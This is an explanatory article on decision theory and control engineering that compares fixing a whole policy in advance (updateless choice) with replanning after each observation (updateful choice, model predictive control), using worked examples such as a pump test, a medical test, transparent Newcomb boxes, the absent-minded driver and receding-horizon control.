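# Optimizing a whole policy in advance versus replanning after each observation

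## The two rules and how they are written down

A warehouse manager, a chess program or a robot acts, learns something, and then has to act again. Such a planner can choose its later actions by one of two rules. It can fix a complete plan at the start, with an instruction for everything it might observe, and follow it throughout. Or it can choose again after each observation, using what it has learned so far. Decision theorists call the first rule *updateless* and the second *updateful*. The standard engineering form of the second is model predictive control, in which a computer repeatedly solves a short planning problem from the current state and carries out only the first action of each solution.

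The two rules often produce the same behaviour, so a person can build planners for years without asking which rule the planners follow. In some problems, though, the rules produce different behaviour, with a difference in value that can be very large. A small example shows what each rule involves.

### A two-step decision tree

Suppose a planner maintains a pump that is equally likely to be sound or worn. At the first step, the planner can test the pump, at a cost of 4, or skip the test. The test gives a noisy reading 80% of the time if the pump is worn and 20% of the time if it is sound, and a quiet reading otherwise. At the second step, the planner either runs the pump, which is worth 100 if sound and nothing if worn, or replaces it, which is worth 60 in either case.

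A *history* is the sequence of actions and observations up to a given moment. The planner must act at four histories in this tree: the empty history at the start, "tested, noisy", "tested, quiet", and "skipped". A *policy* gives an action, or a probability for each action, at every possible history. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) defines a policy as a function from histories to next actions, without probabilities, and the pump example will do the same. Two actions at each of four histories make 2⁴ = 16 policies, but many of these differ only at histories they never reach, so there are only six distinct courses of behaviour. A policy's actions can depend on the reading, whereas an *open-loop plan* is a fixed sequence of actions, such as "test, then run".

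The *prior* is the planner's set of probabilities before an observation, here 0.5 for a worn pump. The planner updates the prior on the observation by Bayes' rule to get the *posterior*. After a noisy reading, the probability of a worn pump is (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8, and after a quiet one it is 0.2.

Judged by the prior, before anything has happened, the six courses of behaviour have these values:

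| Behaviour | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Skip the test, run | 50 |
| Skip the test, replace | 60 |
| Test, run whatever the reading | 46 |
| Test, replace whatever the reading | 56 |
| Test, run if noisy, replace if quiet | 36 |
| Test, replace if noisy, run if quiet | 66 |

The last row is the *ex ante optimal policy*, the one with the highest expected value under the prior. A planner that replans after each observation arrives at the same policy through a different calculation. If the reading is noisy, running is worth 0.2 × 100 = 20 and replacing is worth 60, so it replaces. If the reading is quiet, running is worth 80, so it runs. The two readings are equally likely, so at the outset testing is worth (60 + 80) / 2 − 4 = 66, compared with 60 for skipping the test, and it tests. After a noisy reading, the replanner leaves the quiet reading out of its calculation. The quiet reading is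 now an *unrealized branch*, a course of events that the prior allowed but observation has ruled out.

### The formulas

Write h for a history, z for a complete history that runs to the last step, U(z) for the utility of z, and P(z | π) for the prior probability that z comes about if the planner follows policy π. The ex ante optimal policy is

π* = argmax over π of Σ P(z | π) U(z),

where the sum runs over every complete history. The updateless rule is to take the action π*(h) on reaching h, whatever has happened on the way there.

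In the pump example, the policy affects events only through the actions the planner actually takes, but P(z | π) also allows for broader cases. Diffractor's *UDT1.01* (2024), a series of posts on making the updateless rule computable, starts from an environment where the chance of the next observation depends on the current history and on the entire policy, including what the planner would do at histories that never occur. Such an environment is *policy-dependent*, usually because somebody in it can predict the planner.

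For the updateful rule, let o be the next observation. At history h the planner takes

a*(h) = argmax over a of Σ P(o | h, a) V(h, a, o),

where the sum runs over observations and V is the value of the history that results. At the end of the tree V equals U. Everywhere else V(h) is the highest value of that same sum over the available actions, so V stands for the planned continuation: what the planner expects if it goes on choosing by this rule. Everitt and colleagues write value recursively in much the same way, with utility arriving in instalments as each observation comes in. The posterior enters through P(o | h, a), because the history stands to the right of the bar.

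Utility and initial beliefs are identical in the two formulas. What changes is whether the planner conditions on h before it scores its options. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, isolate this feature by setting three theories of choice side by side:

- causal decision theory: E[U | do(action), observations]
- evidential decision theory: E[U | action, observations]
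- functional decision theory: E[U | do(decision rule)]

Here "do" marks an intervention, meaning something set from outside rather than a fact learned. The first two theories differ on whether an action counts as evidence, but both condition on what the agent has seen. The third does not condition on observations, and MacDermott and colleagues call that property alone "updatelessness". They also say that an updateless version of causal decision theory would behave like functional decision theory in their test case, so the property does not depend on a special view of causation.

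That test case is a variant of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. One holds $1,000. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has put $1 million in the other if and only if it predicted that the agent, on seeing the million, would leave the $1,000 behind. When an agent sees the million, the posterior expected value is $1,001,000 for taking both boxes and $1,000,000 for taking only the million, so the updateful rule is to take both. The prior expected value of always taking both boxes is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, because the million is there only when the predictor errs. The prior expected value of taking only the million when it is there, and both boxes when it is not, is 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010.

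Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, argue from cases like this that searching over policies instead of actions, which they call policy selection, does better whenever the two methods disagree. They point out that an agent that selects policies can always select the policy of conditioning on everything it sees, while an agent that conditions on everything cannot always imitate policy selection. This is hard to fault as a claim about value under the prior, since the maximum over all policies cannot be lower than the value of any one of them. But the updateless agent can still do worse at some histories. The agent that sees the million and leaves the $1,000 is $1,000 poorer than it could have been, and people who reject the updateless rule think this is the comparison that counts once the agent has seen what is in the boxes.

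### Dynamic consistency

A planner is *dynamically consistent* if a plan it judged best at the start is still judged best at each later history it reaches. The updateful planner is consistent in the pump example, where it still chooses to replace after a noisy reading. It is inconsistent in the transparent boxes example, because it judges leaving the $1,000 best before the predictor acts but judges taking the $1,000 best once it sees the million. The reference entry on updateless decision theory at the online forum LessWrong describes a practical test, which is to give the agent a chance to commit early and check whether it ever strictly prefers a different choice from the one it would make in the moment. The updateless planner passes by construction because it always judges by the prior.

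Everitt and colleagues use nearly the same name for a weaker property. They call a policy "time consistent" when its action at every history is the best one according to the value function there, given that the policy will also choose all later actions. A planner with this property correctly predicts its own later actions, but it may still fall short of the ex ante optimum. For example, an updateful agent that foresees its own choices in the transparent boxes problem knows from the start that it will take both boxes, and it does so, with an expected payoff of $11,000. The weaker property does rule out planners whose objective changes from one step to the next. Everitt and colleagues note that a planning window of fixed length that slides forward with each step, known as a *receding horizon*, can produce this fault, and that a fixed end date avoids it.

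### When the planner computes, and what it scores

Whether a rule is updateless depends on which probabilities and which branches it uses to score its options, not on when it does the computation. The names suggest that an updateless planner does all its computation beforehand and a replanning one computes as it goes, and people often implement them that way.

*The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (Bellman, 1954) shows how to solve a multi-stage problem recursively, by deriving the best return with N stages to go from the best return with N − 1. An engineer can run this recursion for every state before the process starts and store the best actions in a table for the machine to look up. Although the actions are computed in advance, the machine's behaviour is still updateful, because each entry is the best action judged by what can still happen from that state.

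The opposite combination is also possible. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai (2009) proposed an algorithm that starts work only when it receives an input, which contains all of the agent's memories and sensory data. It then looks for the output with the highest expected utility across all the possible worlds the agent cares about, including those the input contradicts. Dai observes that worlds the output cannot influence don't affect the comparison, so there is no need to set their probabilities to zero and rescale the rest. A comment under the post describes a related procedure that works out what the agent's creator, given unlimited time, would have entered for this input in a giant lookup table of optimal outputs, and returns that entry.

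*Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) sets out both versions of the algorithm formally. The later one, UDT1.1, computes an expected utility for each complete mapping from inputs to outputs. This calculation does not depend on any input, so the agent can either do it once and remember the best mapping or redo it after every observation. Redoing it will give the same answer, provided the agent still has the original prior and breaks ties in the same way.

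A rule can search over whole policies and still be updateful. One of the planners that Everitt and colleagues define treats its entire future policy as evidence about the next observation, but it also conditions on the history so far. Dai's first version, UDT1, instead scores by the prior but picks an output only for the input at hand, which can fail. In an example from LessWrong's entry, an agent sees how a coin has landed and chooses between $10 and $20. It gets nothing if a simulation of the same agent, shown the other side of the coin, chooses differently. If the agent expects its counterpart to take $10, taking $10 is the better single choice, so both can end up taking $10. A search over whole policies finds "take $20 on either side" at once. From here on, "the updateless rule" means the whole-policy version.

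A planner that optimizes its whole policy in advance still uses what it observes. Dai's post gives the example of an urn with five red and five white balls. The agent watches balls being drawn and predicts the probability that the next one is red, under a logarithmic score. The mapping from histories to predictions with the best average score over all possible orders of drawing is to predict the share of red among the remaining balls, which is 0.5 at first and 4/9 after one red ball. Bayes' rule gives the same numbers. Diffractor writes that observations "are for locating yourself" in the tree; the planner uses them to find which instruction applies.

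### Three literatures and their words

Bellman's work came first. He described the classical approach as listing every feasible policy, computing the return from each and choosing the policy with the largest return, which was hopeless except in small problems. *Dynamic Programming* (Bellman, 1956) gives an example in which two decisions at each of ten stages make a problem in twenty dimensions, and asking only for the best decision in the current situation reduces it to two. The principle of optimality justifies this step. It says that the decisions remaining after the first must form an optimal policy for the state that the first one produced. Replanning therefore reached the same optimum as enumeration with less computation.

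Economists came to the subject by asking when a person would stick to a plan after reconsidering it. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagined a consumer who spreads a fixed stock of consumption over time and is free to revise the plan later. Strotz left out risk and uncertainty, so this consumer learns nothing new. The consumer may still abandon the plan, because the weight on a future pleasure depends on how far off it is. In an example from LessWrong's entry, someone may be indifferent between $100 in one week and $200 in two, yet clearly prefer $200 in a year and a week to $100 in a year. Strotz proved that, with weights that depend on delay, the consumer confirms the original plan at every later date only if the discount rate is constant. The relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is then the same in 1956 as it is in 1957. Strotz's inconsistency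 therefore comes from shifting preferences, whereas the one in the transparent boxes comes from conditioning on an observation while preferences stay fixed. A planner can have both inconsistencies at once, and removing one does not remove the other.

The third literature developed on LessWrong in 2009. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* dates counterfactual mugging, the puzzle that made the issue vivid on the site, to March of that year. It dates Dai's post to 13 August and notes that the post did not yet use the name "updateless decision theory". The idea had forerunners in philosophy. Soares and Fallenstein credit David Gauthier, who in 1994 advocated making decisions by choosing among global policies.

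The vocabularies line up roughly as follows, with the terms used from here on in the first column.

| Used here | Dynamic programming and control | Economics | Updateless decision theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Policy | Plan | Policy, strategy, input-output mapping |
| Ex ante optimal policy | Optimal policy | Optimal plan of the present moment | Best policy by prior beliefs |
| Replanning | Deciding from the current state | Reconsidering the plan | Updating, conditioning on observation |
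| Dynamic consistency | Time consistency | Consistency; for Strotz, "harmony" | Dynamic consistency |

The words "plan" and "policy" can mislead a reader of the older papers. Strotz's "plan" is a single path through time, which is enough when there is nothing to observe. Bellman in 1954 first defined a policy as a sequence of decisions, which reads like an open-loop plan, but then treated it as a prescription that depends on the current state.

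## Checking whether the two rules will agree

The two rules led to the same actions for the pump but different ones for the transparent boxes. Soares and Fallenstein remark that conditioning on observations is usually the best policy, and a short theorem gives conditions under which it is. An engineer can check a planning problem against these conditions. If the problem meets all of them, both rules yield the same expected utility, and the engineer can choose whichever needs fewer resources or is more convenient.

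### The agreement result

Let π* be an ex ante optimal policy, and let h be any history that the planner reaches with positive probability under π*. The theorem is that π* from h onwards is also optimal under the posterior at h.

The proof starts from the law of total expectation: an overall average equals the average within each group of cases, weighted by the probability of the group. Here one group consists of the complete histories that pass through h, and the other of those that do not. The prior value of a policy π is then

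P(h | π) × E[U | h, π] + Σ P(z | π) U(z),

where the sum covers only the complete histories that miss h. The term E[U | h, π] is the expected utility by the posterior at h, if the planner follows π from there on.

If some other continuation from h had a higher posterior value than the one in π*, a new policy could switch to it at h and copy π* everywhere else. The probability of reaching h would stay the same, because the planner takes the same actions on the way there. The sum would also stay the same, because histories that miss h contain none of the altered actions. Only E[U | h, π] would change, and it would increase. The new policy would therefore have a higher prior value than π*, which is impossible if π* is the best policy.

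Conversely, a replanner that works backwards from the last step expects at the start exactly what π* is worth, because its V(h) is the highest posterior value available at h, and the posterior at the empty history is the prior. If two actions tie, the two rules may lead to different choices, but the expected utility is the same. In *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (2010), LessWrong contributor AlephNeil described this case, in which a player who forgets nothing and faces only chance can use posteriors to solve the whole game backwards, provided the game is sure to end.

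### The checklist

The argument needs five conditions.

1. Outcomes depend only on the actions that the planner actually takes. Otherwise a new instruction at h could change what happens on histories that miss h, and the sum would not stay the same. Everitt and colleagues regard this as accurate for a program that plays chess or Go, where the environment has no information about the player except its moves. It is often false when other agents run the same source code or can predict the planner.
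2. The planner maximizes the expectation of one fixed utility function. An expectation splits into separate groups of histories, so an improvement in one group always improves the total. The utility function at h must also be the one that the planner had at the start.
3. The planner forgets nothing. The new policy changes the instruction at h alone, which is possible only if the planner can tell h apart from every other history. *Conditional Recall* (2025) breaks the requirement into three parts: players never forget what they did, they never forget what they knew, and they can always tell past, present and future apart.
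4. Both rules use the same model and look ahead to the end. The posterior at h has to come from the original prior by Bayes' rule, and the replanner has to count everything up to the last step.
5. The replanner correctly predicts its own later choices. When it values an action now, it has to assume the continuation that it will in fact carry out.

### A medical test

A doctor has to decide whether to treat a patient whose prior probability of illness is 0.3. A test gives the right answer 90% of the time, whether the patient is ill or well. Treatment is worth +10 if the patient is ill and −4 if the patient is well, and withholding it is worth 0. A policy specifies whether to treat after each of the two test results, so there are four policies.

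| Policy | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Treat whatever the result | 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 4 | 0.20 |
| Never treat | 0 | 0 |
| Treat only if positive | 0.27 × 10 − 0.07 × 4 | 2.42 |
| Treat only if negative | 0.03 × 10 − 0.63 × 4 | −2.22 |

The ex ante optimal policy is to treat only if the result is positive. A doctor who replans after seeing the result instead calculates the value of treating from the posterior probability of illness. A positive result has probability 0.27 + 0.07 = 0.34, so the posterior after it is 0.27 / 0.34, or about 0.79. Treating is then worth about 7.12, so the doctor treats. After a negative result, the posterior is 0.03 / 0.66, or about 0.05, and treating is worth about −3.36, so the doctor does not treat.

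In the formula from the proof, a positive result contributes 0.34 × 7.12 = 2.42 to the prior value, and a negative result contributes nothing. Someone who has programmed both rules can test the code by checking that the posterior values, weighted by the probabilities of the histories, add up to the value that the planner computed in advance.

The two rules can agree on the best policy and still rank the others differently. Under the prior, treating every patient (0.20) is better than treating none (0), but after a negative result, treating none is better by 3.36. A doctor who reverses that ranking after seeing the result is still dynamically consistent, because neither policy was best at the start. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) allows such reversals. Its axiom of dynamic consistency requires the same preferences before and after the agent picks an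 action, but does not require them to hold in every state that chance may then produce.

### Prediction without updating

The updateless calculation in the medical example never used a posterior. Wei Dai's example in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, an urn of five red and five white balls, shows step by step why the best mapping from histories to predictions matches Bayes' rule. Dai writes it as a short program in which a number fixes the order of the balls. Before each draw, the agent sees the list of colours so far and reports the probability q that the next ball is red. The program then adds log₂ q to the score if the ball is red and log₂(1 − q) if it is white.

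Consider the mapping's entry for the list "red". A change to it affects only the orders that begin with a red ball, which are half of the total. In 4/9 of those, the second ball is red as well. The entry therefore contributes

½ × [4/9 × log₂ q + 5/9 × log₂(1 − q)]

to the average score over all orders, and this is highest at q = 4/9, the Bayesian figure. The orders that begin with white add the same amount whatever q is. The factor ½ plays the part of P(h | π) in the proof: it changes how much the entry matters without changing which value is best.

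In Dai's sample run the balls come out red, red, white, white, then three red and three white. The predictions are 0.5, 0.444, 0.375, 0.429, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25, and then 0 once the red balls have run out. The total score is −7.98, and it would be the same for any other order, because the 252 possible colour sequences are equally likely and log₂ 252 is 7.98. An agent that ignored the draws and always answered 0.5 would score −10.

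Dai adds that the agent could find good predictions by brute force, generating random functions and keeping the one with the best average. This search doesn't resemble Bayesian reasoning, but it will tend towards Bayesian predictions. When the conditions hold, updating is a shortcut that gives the entry for the current list without filling in the rest.

### Histories of probability zero

The theorem covers only histories that the planner has some chance of reaching. If P(h | π*) is zero, the first term of the formula is also zero whatever the planner would do at h, so the prior value gives no reason to prefer one instruction at h over another.

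In the pump example, the best policy tests the pump, so the history "skipped" never occurs. Two of the 16 policies test the pump and respond correctly to both readings, and both are worth 66. They differ only in what they do if the test is skipped. The first replaces the pump (worth 60) and the second runs it (worth 50). Pitis adopts indifference between two such policies as an axiom, the "irrelevance of unrealizable actions". But if a fault causes the machine to skip the test, following the second policy yields 10 less than following the first. At that point, a replanner would calculate that replacing the pump is better.

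Rare histories cause a milder form of the problem. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a player who could gain 1 by changing an action at a point that it reaches with small probability ε. The expected gain is 1 when calculated from that point but only ε when calculated from the start. Similarly, a program that stops searching once it is within 0.01 of the best prior value can leave a mistake that loses 10 at a history with probability 0.001.

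One remedy is to solve the problem backwards from the end, which finds the best action for every history, including those the planner doesn't expect to reach. Another is to require the policy to stay optimal even off the expected path, as Halpern and Pass (2014) do in *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games* for a player who commits to a strategy before the game. Neither remedy helps with an observation to which the prior assigned zero probability. Bayes' rule then divides by zero, so the planner has no posterior to replan with and needs a better model.

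### Forgetting: the absent-minded driver

The standard example of forgetting comes from *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997). A driver is heading home on a highway with two exits. Taking the first exit is worth 0, taking the second is worth 4, and continuing past both is worth 1. The exits look alike, and the driver cannot remember whether one has already gone by.

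A driver who could keep count of the exits would earn 4. This driver must continue with the same probability p at both exits, so the expected payoff is p² + 4p(1 − p). It is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

Suppose the driver replans at an exit. Let α be the probability that it is the first one. If the driver will use a new p from now on, the expected payoff seems to be

α[p² + 4p(1 − p)] + (1 − α)[p + 4(1 − p)].

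Under the original plan, the driver reaches the second exit two-thirds as often as the first, so α = 0.6, and the best p is now 1/3. A driver who used 1/3 at both exits would earn only 1 on average. Replanning repeatedly, adjusting α each time, leads to p = 4/9, which is worth about 1.19. Piccione and Rubinstein call this a paradox because the driver's preferences have not changed and the driver has learned nothing new, since the driver knew from the start that an exit would come.

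In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry reply that the considerations at the two stages differ but that there is no inconsistency. The error is in the formula, which applies the new p at both exits and also weighs the exits separately. It therefore counts a trip that passes both exits twice, as a reader pointed out under Dai's LessWrong post of the same name (2009). If the driver instead treats the probability of continuing at the other exit as fixed at 2/3, continuing and leaving are both worth 1.6, so the driver has no reason to change the plan.

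Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, prove in general that a planner with an ex ante optimal policy has no reason to change it when it reconsiders in this way. The same can be true of a worse policy. In one of their games, the best policy is worth 5/4, but a planner that starts with a particular policy worth 1 has no reason to leave it. So a replanner with careful beliefs will keep the best policy if it already has it, but may never find it otherwise. Dai's post suggests remembering the plan made at the start, or recomputing it at each exit. The driver then also doesn't have to choose a value for α. *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2025) notes the same advantage for a negotiator who cannot tell which round of bargaining it is.

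*Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games* (2016) points out that forgetting can make the two rules disagree even if the planner never meets the same decision twice. The 2024 paper by Tewolde and colleagues gives a simple example. A player chooses left or right, forgets the choice, and chooses again. Two rights score 2, two lefts score 1, and a mismatch scores 0. A player who expects to go left the second time should go left now, and a player who believes the first choice was left should go left again. A player who replans at each choice can therefore stay with two lefts, however large the reward for two rights.

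Such cases are less unusual for machines than for drivers. Tewolde and colleagues describe a driving assistant that must estimate a human driver's skill but may not store information about that person. They also mention systems spread over many computers, where one part acts without the data another part has just received.

### What each failed condition leads to

Failures of the last two conditions are faults in a particular replanner, and better engineering can remove them. Everitt and colleagues attribute changes of plan to an agent that incorrectly predicts its own actions. Suppose the pump's replanner values the test as if it will replace the pump whatever the reading. It then values testing at 56, so it skips the test and earns 60 instead of 66. A planning window that stops before the end can cause a similar loss, because the replanner counts the cost of an action but not the benefit.

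A disagreement is harder to judge when the two rules use different models. If the replanning doctor believes that only 4% of such patients are ill, the posterior after a positive result is 0.27. That is below the 4/14 (about 0.29) at which treatment breaks even, so the doctor never treats. Under the original prior, this loses 2.42 per patient. But if 4% is the better estimate, the policy chosen in advance needs correcting. Choosing between the two rules can't settle which estimate is right.

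If the objective isn't the expected value of one fixed utility function, the plan that was best at the start can look wrong later, even if the planner forgets nothing and nobody predicts its behavior. This can happen with limits on risk, worst-case criteria, or preferences that change over time, like those of Strotz's consumer.

When an agent forgets, the ex ante optimal policy is still the benchmark, but it is harder to compute. With perfect recall, an algorithm can find the best policy in time polynomial in the size of the decision tree. Tewolde and colleagues showed in 2023 that the problem is NP-hard with forgetting, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

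The gap between the two rules can be widest when outcomes depend on the policy itself, as in the transparent boxes example. AlephNeil observes that one can treat a predictor as a second appearance of the planner, in a position that the planner cannot tell apart from its real one. This turns the problem into one of forgetting, and the replanner can then sometimes match the policy planned in advance if it has the right beliefs about where it is. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, start from the original Newcomb's problem, where the agent cannot see whether the million is there. An agent that gives probability ½ to being the predictor's simulation expects to gain $499,500 by leaving the $1,000, even if it counts only what its action causes. Cooper and colleagues show that suitable beliefs can support the ex ante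 optimal policy whenever the predictor's response varies smoothly with the agent's probabilities of choosing each action. If the response can jump, no reasonable beliefs support that policy in some cases.

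## Running a replanner: model predictive control and the cost of its shortcuts

In an ordinary planning problem, where nobody predicts the planner and its goals stay fixed, an exact replanner does as well as the ex ante optimal policy. But a computer that has to steer a vehicle or run a chemical plant rarely has time to work through everything that might happen until the end, so engineers have it solve a simpler problem at each step, usually with model predictive control (MPC). The simplifications can make MPC fall short of the optimum even when updating does no harm.

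### The loop

Control engineers usually minimize a cost instead of maximizing a utility. Grüne, in *Dynamic Programming, Optimal Control and Model Predictive Control*, sets out the planning problem as follows. Write x₀ for the current state, u₀ for the control applied now, and f for the model that predicts the next state. The computer chooses N controls to minimize

ℓ(x₀, u₀) + … + ℓ(x_{N−1}, u_{N−1}) + F(x_N),

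where each state follows from the one before by x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k).

The *stage cost* ℓ is the cost of a single step, such as fuel burnt plus a penalty for being away from a target. The *terminal cost* F stands in for everything after the window of N steps. Leaving it out amounts to assuming that nothing after the window matters. The plan also has to respect constraints, such as the maximum thrust of a motor or the edge of a road, and engineers sometimes require it to end in a particular set of states. The loop then has four steps:

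1. Measure the current state and use it as x₀.
2. Solve the planning problem for the next N steps.
3. Apply u₀ and discard the rest of the plan.
4. At the next time step, return to step 1.

Each plan is a fixed sequence of controls, but the loop as a whole reacts to events, because every plan starts from a new measurement. It therefore defines a policy, usually one without an explicit formula. (In explicit MPC, engineers compute this policy in advance and store it.)

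*Approximation properties of receding horizon optimal control* (Grüne, 2016) gives a small example. The next state is 2x + u, so the state doubles at each step if no control is applied. The state must stay between −0.5 and 0.5, and a control u has cost u². Suppose the state is 0.5, the window is two steps long, and there is no terminal cost. The lowest-cost plan is to apply −0.6 and then −0.3, which takes the state to 0.4 and back to 0.5. The computer applies −0.6, measures 0.4, and plans again. Its new plan starts with −0.44 instead of −0.3, even though the model was exact and nothing unexpected happened.

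### Why a sliding window changes the plan

The penalty for drifting back to 0.5 is small only if no further steps follow. At the next step, the planning window moves forward to include one more step, and the penalty no longer looks small.

This does not happen when the end date is fixed. Grüne states the dynamic programming result that once the first control of a best N-step plan has been applied, the rest is a best plan for the remaining N − 1 steps. A planner whose window shrinks towards a fixed end solves that shorter problem, so it arrives at the same plan as before. If the planner instead adds a new step at the far end each time, it solves a different problem, so its plan can change.

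Lattimore and Hutter (2011) prove in *Time Consistent Discounting* that a planner keeps to its plans in every environment if and only if its weights on future rewards always stay proportional to the weights it gave them at the start. A fixed end date meets this condition because every remaining step has weight 1 throughout. With a two-step window, step 3 has weight 0 at step 1 and weight 1 at step 2, while the weight on step 2 stays at 1. This changes the ratio between the two weights, so the planner's preference between rewards at those steps can change too. Strotz's result for consumers, that only a constant discount rate is consistent, is the special case in which the weights depend only on delay.

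An agent that replans over a short moving window can put off collecting a reward forever. In an example from the same paper, an agent can collect a single reward at any step, and the reward grows the longer it waits: 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. An agent with a two-step window compares 1/2 now with 2/3 at the next step and waits. At the next step it compares 2/3 with 3/4 and waits again. It never collects the reward because it always plans to do so one step later. An agent with a fixed lifetime of ten steps would wait until the tenth and collect 10/11. One that discounts by a factor of 0.9 per step would collect 3/4 at the third step.

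Lattimore and Hutter note that game-playing programs often search to a fixed depth and rarely fail this badly, presumably because few games have such a reward structure. They also prove that small departures from consistent weights, such as rounding errors, can cause only small losses.

A short window can lose value even if the planner never revises its plan. Suppose a project costs 2 now and returns 5 three steps later. A planner at step t that looks only at steps t to t + 2 counts the cost but misses the return, so it values the project at −2 and rejects it. If the same offer comes up at every step, the planner rejects it every time, forgoing a net gain of 3 each time. A planner with a fixed end date accepts every project that will pay out before the end.

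Discounting at a constant rate makes a planner consistent but doesn't guarantee that it looks far enough ahead. With a factor of 0.7 per step, the return is worth 5 × 0.7³ = 1.715 now, so the planner rejects the project every time. That is sensible if the owner really is that impatient. If the engineer added the discount only to make the calculation easier, rejecting the project is the same loss in another form. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* points out that however far ahead a discounting planner effectively looks, some task will require it to look further.

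### How long the window has to be

In the doubling example, the best infinite plan steers the state towards zero at a total cost of 0.75. The replanner with a two-step window settles at a state of 1/3, and holding it there costs about 0.11 per step for ever. With a five-step window it settles at about 0.047, which costs 0.0022 per step, and with a ten-step window the cost is about 0.000002 per step. Every plan still ends by drifting to the edge of the permitted range, but here constant postponement helps, because the replanner never carries out that part.

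Grüne's survey contains a general result of this kind. Under suitable conditions, the cost of running the loop for K steps and then continuing optimally is at most the optimal cost plus K × δ(N), where δ(N) shrinks to zero as the window N grows. The main condition is that good plans of any length spend most of their time near one best resting state. Economists and control theorists call this the turnpike property. It explains why a planner can often ignore the distant future, because the best first move is toward that resting state in any case.

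If the stage cost penalizes distance from a target, the ratio of the loop's total cost to the optimum is also bounded. The bound depends on how large the best plan's cost can be relative to the lowest single-step cost from the same state. Suppose the best plan's cost is never more than 5 times that single-step cost, for plans of any length. By the sharper of the survey's two formulas, the shortest window with any guarantee is then nine steps, and it guarantees only that the loop's total cost is at most 5.2 times the optimum. With a 20-step window, the total cost is at most about 6% above the optimum.

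A terminal cost F can replace some of this length. For the project, it would be enough to credit the planner with 5 for any investment that has yet to pay out when the window ends. For problems with a target, the standard requirement is that from any state where a plan may end, some permitted control leads to another such state, and the cost of that step plus F at the new state is no more than F at the old one. F is then at least the cost of continuing, and Grüne shows that the loop's total cost cannot exceed the cost of its first plan. Such an F is hard to find, and for problems without a target, such as maximizing a plant's profit, Grüne knew of no systematic method.

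Siddig, Song and Khademi (2021), in *Rolling Horizon Policies in Multistage Stochastic Programming*, study random problems in which the planner does allow for later observations inside its window. If no step costs more than κ in absolute value and the discount factor is γ, a window of τ steps loses at most

2γ^τ κ / (1 − γ).

With κ = 1 and a tolerated loss of 0.1, a discount factor of 0.9 gives a window of 51 steps, and a factor of 0.99 gives 757. These are worst-case figures that use no information about the problem except κ and γ, so a much shorter window may be enough. Siddig and colleagues therefore suggest estimating the necessary length empirically. For a sample of states, they lengthen the window until the first decision stops changing, then fit a regression that predicts the necessary length from the state. In their application to hydroelectric planning, the predictor is the amount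 of electricity the plants could generate from the available water.

### Plans that ignore later observations

Suppose a planner can take a certain reward of 0.6 now, or wait, see how a fair coin lands, and then earn 1 by naming the side that came up. The ex ante optimal policy is to wait and name that side, which is worth 1. An open-loop planner has to choose "heads" or "tails" before the toss. Either plan has an expected value of 0.5, so it takes the 0.6.

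Had it waited, the loop would have replanned after the toss and named the right side. The planner goes wrong because its valuation leaves out its own ability to react. Lengthening the window doesn't help, since every fixed sequence that names a side has an even chance of being wrong. For two actions a₀ and a₁ with an observation in between, the two valuations are

- open-loop: max over a₀ and a₁ of E[U]
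- with feedback: max over a₀ of E[ max over a₁ of E[U | observation] ]

The expected value of the best plan with feedback is never lower than that of the best open-loop plan, because a planner with feedback can always ignore the observations. But planning with feedback takes more work. With two possible observations after each action, a plan with feedback for ten decisions contains 1,023 actions, compared with ten for an open-loop plan.

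In *Update-Aware Robust Optimal Model Predictive Control for Nonlinear Systems*, Wehbeh and Kerrigan (2025) measured the value of feedback in a simulated flight. They used robust MPC, which seeks the best result it can guarantee against any disturbance within known limits. The standard method looks for one sequence of controls that is safe against every such disturbance. Their method treats later decisions as nested problems, so each plan accounts for the corrections the controller will be able to make. Both methods have a fixed end time, so they differ only in whether they plan for feedback.

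The test vehicle was a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, with five decisions half a second apart. It had to climb as high as possible while staying inside a vertical corridor, and an unknown torque disturbed its tilt. Wehbeh and Kerrigan ran 500 simulations and obtained these final heights:

| Corridor half-width | Largest disturbance | Standard robust MPC | With later updates anticipated |
|---|---|---|---|
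| 1 | 0.001 | 42.73 | 50.91 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | No solution | 48.95 |
| 1 | 0.01 | No solution | 42.45 |

In the last two scenarios, no single sequence of thrusts kept the vehicle in the corridor under every possible disturbance, though a controller that corrected its course could. In the scenario the standard controller could solve, it was far too pessimistic, and its first plan guaranteed a height of only about 15, compared with about 48 for the new method. The new method took much longer to compute. In the first scenario it needed 95.7 seconds for a 2.5-second flight, compared with 5.3 seconds for the standard controller. In the worst case, the number of nested problems grows exponentially with the number of steps.

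### Forecasts in place of random quantities

The most common kind of MPC, nominal MPC, replaces every random quantity with a single forecast and plans as if the forecast were certain. If the model is linear, the cost is quadratic and the noise at each step is independent, this gives the same policy as accounting for the noise. For one step, suppose the next state is x + u + w, where u is the control and w is noise with mean zero and variance σ². The expected square of the next state is (x + u)² + σ². The noise adds σ² whatever the control, so it doesn't change the best control.

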